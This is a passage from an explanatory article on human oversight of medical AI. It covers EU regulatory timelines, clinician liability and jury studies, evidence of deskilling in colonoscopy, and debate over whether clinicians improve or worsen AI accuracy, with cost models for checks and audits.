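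These duties will apply to most medical AI. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a device counts as high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority of AI-enabled devices. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may be exempt. Annie had a Class I registration in the UK, and Article 14 might not apply to a summarising tool in the corresponding EU class, even though a false diagnosis can harm patients.

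An amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. The duties for high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product start on 2 December 2027. Industry groups had wanted the medical device rules to replace the AI Act's requirements. Legislators refused, but they gave the European Commission power to limit requirements that duplicate those rules.

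The duties may also change before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed regulating these products mainly under the medical device rules, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision of those rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Depending on the final text, Article 14, a version of it written into device law, or both may require manufacturers to show that clinicians can oversee their tools.

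## Liability, lasting skill and the case against the human check

Rules that put clinicians in charge of an AI tool also influence who takes the blame when the tool is wrong. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is the national body for the US state boards that license and discipline doctors. Its policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm that results.

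Under the policy, doctors who follow an AI's recommendation should be able to explain why, even if the patient does well. Doctors who depart from it should record their reason and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm. Failing to apply human judgement to any output violates a doctor's professional duties. Even when an algorithm is too complex to understand, the policy calls for the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output. Doctors will often struggle to do this because the heat maps and written rationales available to them may bear little relation to how the model works.

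### The liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that clinicians may end up absorbing legal liability for AI, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. In their example, a tool recommends starting insulin. The doctor can accept or replace the recommendation, but had no part in producing it and may not know that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

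In England, the doctor is also the easiest party to sue. A patient who sues the developer over a defective product has to identify and prove the defect, which may take expensive expert evidence when the software is opaque. The main product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't seem to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital usually pays because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. But the court must first find the doctor at fault. The doctor can then ask the developer to share the cost, unless the developer has excluded such claims by contract.

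A contract also mattered in an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death, which involved a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

Hospitals can make the problem worse. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys an accurate tool, asks its doctors only to review the outputs, and gives them more patients because reviewing is supposed to be quick. The doctors don't have time to check properly, so their oversight mainly gives the clinic someone to blame.

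Defenders of the FSMB's position can reply that a doctor who faces no consequences has less reason to check. The boards also only have authority over the people they license, so they couldn't discipline a developer. The FSMB's policy doesn't settle who should pay compensation, and it asks hospitals to train doctors and give them reports on each tool's performance.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Hospitals and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors by products they required doctors to use. This protection could be weak, because if a tool's intended use includes a doctor reviewing every output, a developer could argue that a doctor who missed an error had not used the tool as intended.

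Lawton and colleagues would prefer the tool to predict the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient instead of recommending insulin. Doctors would then have more control over the decisions they answer for. But a wrong prediction may be as hard to spot as a wrong recommendation, so developers would still need to be liable for bad information.

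### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Doctors may have reason to fear overruling an AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported on a study by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues, published in NEJM AI in June 2025. The researchers asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice suits, one against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one against a radiologist who had missed lung cancer. They randomly assigned participants to five versions of the cases, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the abnormality and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate.

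The table shows results for the brain bleed, from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim's article.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who ruled against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its "clear" results are wrong | about 33% |
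| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% ruled against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer.

The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the study doesn't show how jurors treat doctors who correctly overrule an AI. Those doctors rarely end up in court, because overruling the AI didn't harm their patients. But radiologists have to decide before they know whether the AI is right. If they wrongly dismiss its warning, a jury may be about 1.3 times as likely to find against them as if they had worked without AI. Ordering another scan carries little legal risk, even when the scan is unnecessary.

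Suppose a radiologist orders another scan whenever the chance of a bleed is at least 2%. If the expected loss from a missed bleed rises by 30% and nothing else changes, the cut-off falls to about 1.5%, so more patients with false alarms get scans. Bernstein calls this a risk of "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests to protect themselves.

Fear of blame should mainly make radiologists reluctant to dismiss false alarms. It gives them little reason to stay silent about a finding the AI missed, since reporting an extra finding is legally safe. The effect on treatment decisions is harder to predict, because the FSMB expects doctors to justify both following an AI's advice and departing from it.

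The study measured verdicts in hypothetical cases rather than doctors' behaviour, so defensive medicine remains a prediction. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more lenient, so doctors have a reason to want hospitals to measure those rates. According to Bettelheim, Bernstein's team has also found that double-checking AI results could reduce the risk of losing a lawsuit, if doctors have time to do it.

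### Whether the skill to check lasts

A clinician needs much the same skill to catch what a tool misses as to work without it. If the tool does most of the searching, the clinician gets less practice and the skill may fade. The loss may go unnoticed because the tool finds most of what the clinician now overlooks. Unlike automation bias, which affects decisions made with the tool's advice, a loss of skill also shows when the tool is switched off.

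The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

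The study was not randomised, so the patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for some of these differences, but the data cover only six months in one country.

If the loss is real, it could weaken the check considerably. Suppose 1,000 patients have an adenoma, the software misses it in 100 of them, and doctors find 60 of those. If doctors lose a fifth of their ability to find such adenomas, roughly the relative drop in Poland, they find 48. The number of patients whose adenoma nobody finds then rises from 40 to 52.

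A later trial in Norway did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
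|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. Six of the 13 got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

The trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group also had about 17 months between the first and last phases, and improvement through ordinary practice during that time could have hidden some loss.

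The two studies also differed in whether doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors were using it for some patients while the researchers measured their performance on others without it, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. This would reassure a doctor who moves to a hospital without AI, but it is less reassuring where doctors use the software every day, because the loss would last as long as they kept using it.

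Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with the software later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six endoscopists. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline.

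Hospitals can protect clinicians' skills before this question is settled by scheduling some work without the tool and tracking the results. Asking clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the tool's output also gives them practice on every case, which may justify the extra time even if it catches few additional errors. That isn't possible in a colonoscopy when the software's marks appear live, so doctors doing those procedures would need whole sessions without the software.

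### The claim that clinicians make good systems worse

A more radical objection is that the human check may harm patients even when clinicians have the time and skill for it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises an August 2026 JAMA essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it is likely to make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical workflows by 2030. Two of the four have business interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

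Their main evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments, about 20 or more of them medical. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

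Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35), although relatively few experiments allowed the second comparison. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed data from six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

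One likely reason is that experts reject too much good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, but on average the radiologists did no better with its help. Rajpurkar attributes this to "automation neglect", the tendency to give an AI's output too little weight.

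The medical evidence on language models is thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies published by June 2025. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI "did not universally outperform" it, which is a much weaker finding than that clinicians make its results worse. Only two studies could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. Together they suggested that clinicians were 1.59 times as likely to be right with AI as without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost uninformative.

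A larger review of 52 clinical studies concluded that clinicians and AI rarely achieve "full complementarity", according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. It also found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output. This weakens the case for judging first as a way to raise accuracy, though the gain may come from following an AI that is usually right.

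Clinicians with AI may do worse than AI alone because they use it badly, rather than because they have nothing to add. In the randomised study in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with an AI assistant scored below the best models working alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations that the assistant had made. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have produced higher scores than either their actual answers or the assistant's. Combined lists also beat separate ones in the study by Zöller and colleagues.

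### What the comparisons leave out

Most of the evidence in the JAMA essay comes from simulated cases. In one comparison it cites, a Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as accurately as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Such a test shows how well the system reasons, but doctors in practice have those resources. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that these tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of practice, but says they do isolate reasoning that people once thought only experts could do.

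A written case also gives the clinician and the AI the same facts. An experiment based on the electronic record would have removed the advantage Adam Hart had at the bedside. The AMA describes the reverse problem, in which an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the physician can't verify what went into it. Missing context is therefore a reason for a human check only if the clinician knows what the AI lacks.

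An AI can also do well on average but badly for some patients. The essay acknowledges a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. A system that is better overall might still need a human check for those patients, if someone can identify them in advance.

Some of the evidence comes from patients rather than simulations. In a 2023 randomised trial the essay cites, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But insulin dosing has a clear target and frequent measurements, so a wrong dose soon shows up in the patient's blood sugar, and few diagnoses offer feedback like that.

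Some tasks have no single right answer. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated written explanations about end-of-life care in intensive care. An estimated 85% of physician-revised AI drafts were rated highly for medical validity, compared with 65% of texts physicians wrote themselves and 53% of unrevised AI drafts. This was a small study at one hospital, and the ratings don't show how families would have responded.

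Removing the clinician would not settle who is responsible either. Lawton and colleagues expect autonomous systems to test the law, because there will be no clinician to hold liable.

### When a check does more good than harm

Whether a human check helps depends on how often clinicians catch wrong outputs, how often they reject sound ones, and what each mistake costs. The earlier cost model counted only the time a check takes. With false rejections included, a check is worthwhile when

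p × q × L > (1 − p) × f × R + c

where

- p is the share of outputs that are wrong;
- q is the detection rate;
- L is the loss avoided by catching a wrong output;
- f is the false rejection rate;
- R is the loss from rejecting a sound output;
- c is the cost of the time spent checking.

The next table shows how many times larger L has to be than R for the check to break even, ignoring the time it takes. It compares the Imperial physicians with invented reviewers who tell wrong outputs from sound ones equally well (a d′ of about 1.5) but reject far fewer of both.

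| Reviewers | 30% of outputs wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial physicians (catch 83%, reject 29% of sound outputs) | 0.8 | 6.6 | 35 |
| Reluctant reviewers (catch 30%, reject 2% of sound outputs) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 6.6 |

When an experiment measures only accuracy, both mistakes count equally, so the check lowers the score wherever the number in the table is above 1. The Imperial physicians would raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. This helps explain why people raise the accuracy of weak AI but lower that of strong AI. Even if clinicians stay just as skilled, a better AI makes fewer errors for them to catch and produces more sound outputs that they might wrongly reject.

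The conclusion changes when a missed error is much worse than a needless rejection. Suppose 1% of doses are unsafe and missing one is 100 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Both groups then do more good than harm, and the Imperial physicians do about twice as much good as the reluctant reviewers, even though they are far less accurate.

R depends on what happens after a rejection. It may be tiny if the doctor repeats a blood test, but could be as large as L if the doctor replaces a good treatment with a worse one. A hospital can make a check more useful by giving clinicians a quick, safe way to act on doubt, such as a second opinion. The table also keeps detection rates fixed as errors become rarer, which probably makes checks on good tools look better than they are.

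### Checking everything, checking some cases or auditing

Medical organisations mostly favour keeping a clinician in charge of every decision. The AMA insists in its August 2026 framework that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The World Medical Association says in its statement on AI that the physician keeps ultimate clinical responsibility. Checking every output makes most sense when an error could do serious harm and the clinician has evidence the tool lacks, as with drug doses at the bedside. The hospital has to give clinicians time for these checks, or they become the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe.

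Rajpurkar proposes dividing the cases instead. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. In his team's research, AI helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice worsened performance. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also linked dividing the work to better results, but they warn that other features of those experiments could explain the link.

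Dividing the cases between AI and clinicians means that no clinician reads the ones the AI gets wrong with high confidence. It also fits poorly with current policy. The FSMB says that physicians must apply human judgement to any AI output they use. In England, national guidance cited by Lawton and colleagues requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision. A hospital that wanted an AI to read some scans alone would probably need regulators to change these expectations first.

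For low-risk outputs, such as routine appointment letters, a hospital could skip individual checks and audit a random sample. If auditors examine n outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. They therefore need to audit 300 letters to rule out an error rate above 1%, and 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. If they catch only 60% of the errors, they need 5,000 letters for the 0.1% threshold. Audits are thus a poor substitute for individual checks when even one error in 10,000 outputs would be unacceptable.

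An audit can also test whether the human check is worth keeping. A hospital normally sees only the results of clinicians and AI working together, so it can't tell whether either would have done better alone. Khosravi and Huo propose rerunning a random selection of cases with only the clinician or only the AI. A case would be more likely to be rerun if the missing result is hard to predict, and less likely if the rerun is expensive. The hospital records each case's chance of being rerun and weights the results to match, so a rerun case that had a one-in-five chance counts five times. Clinicians who reread cases without AI would also get some of the unaided practice they lose by using the tool every day.
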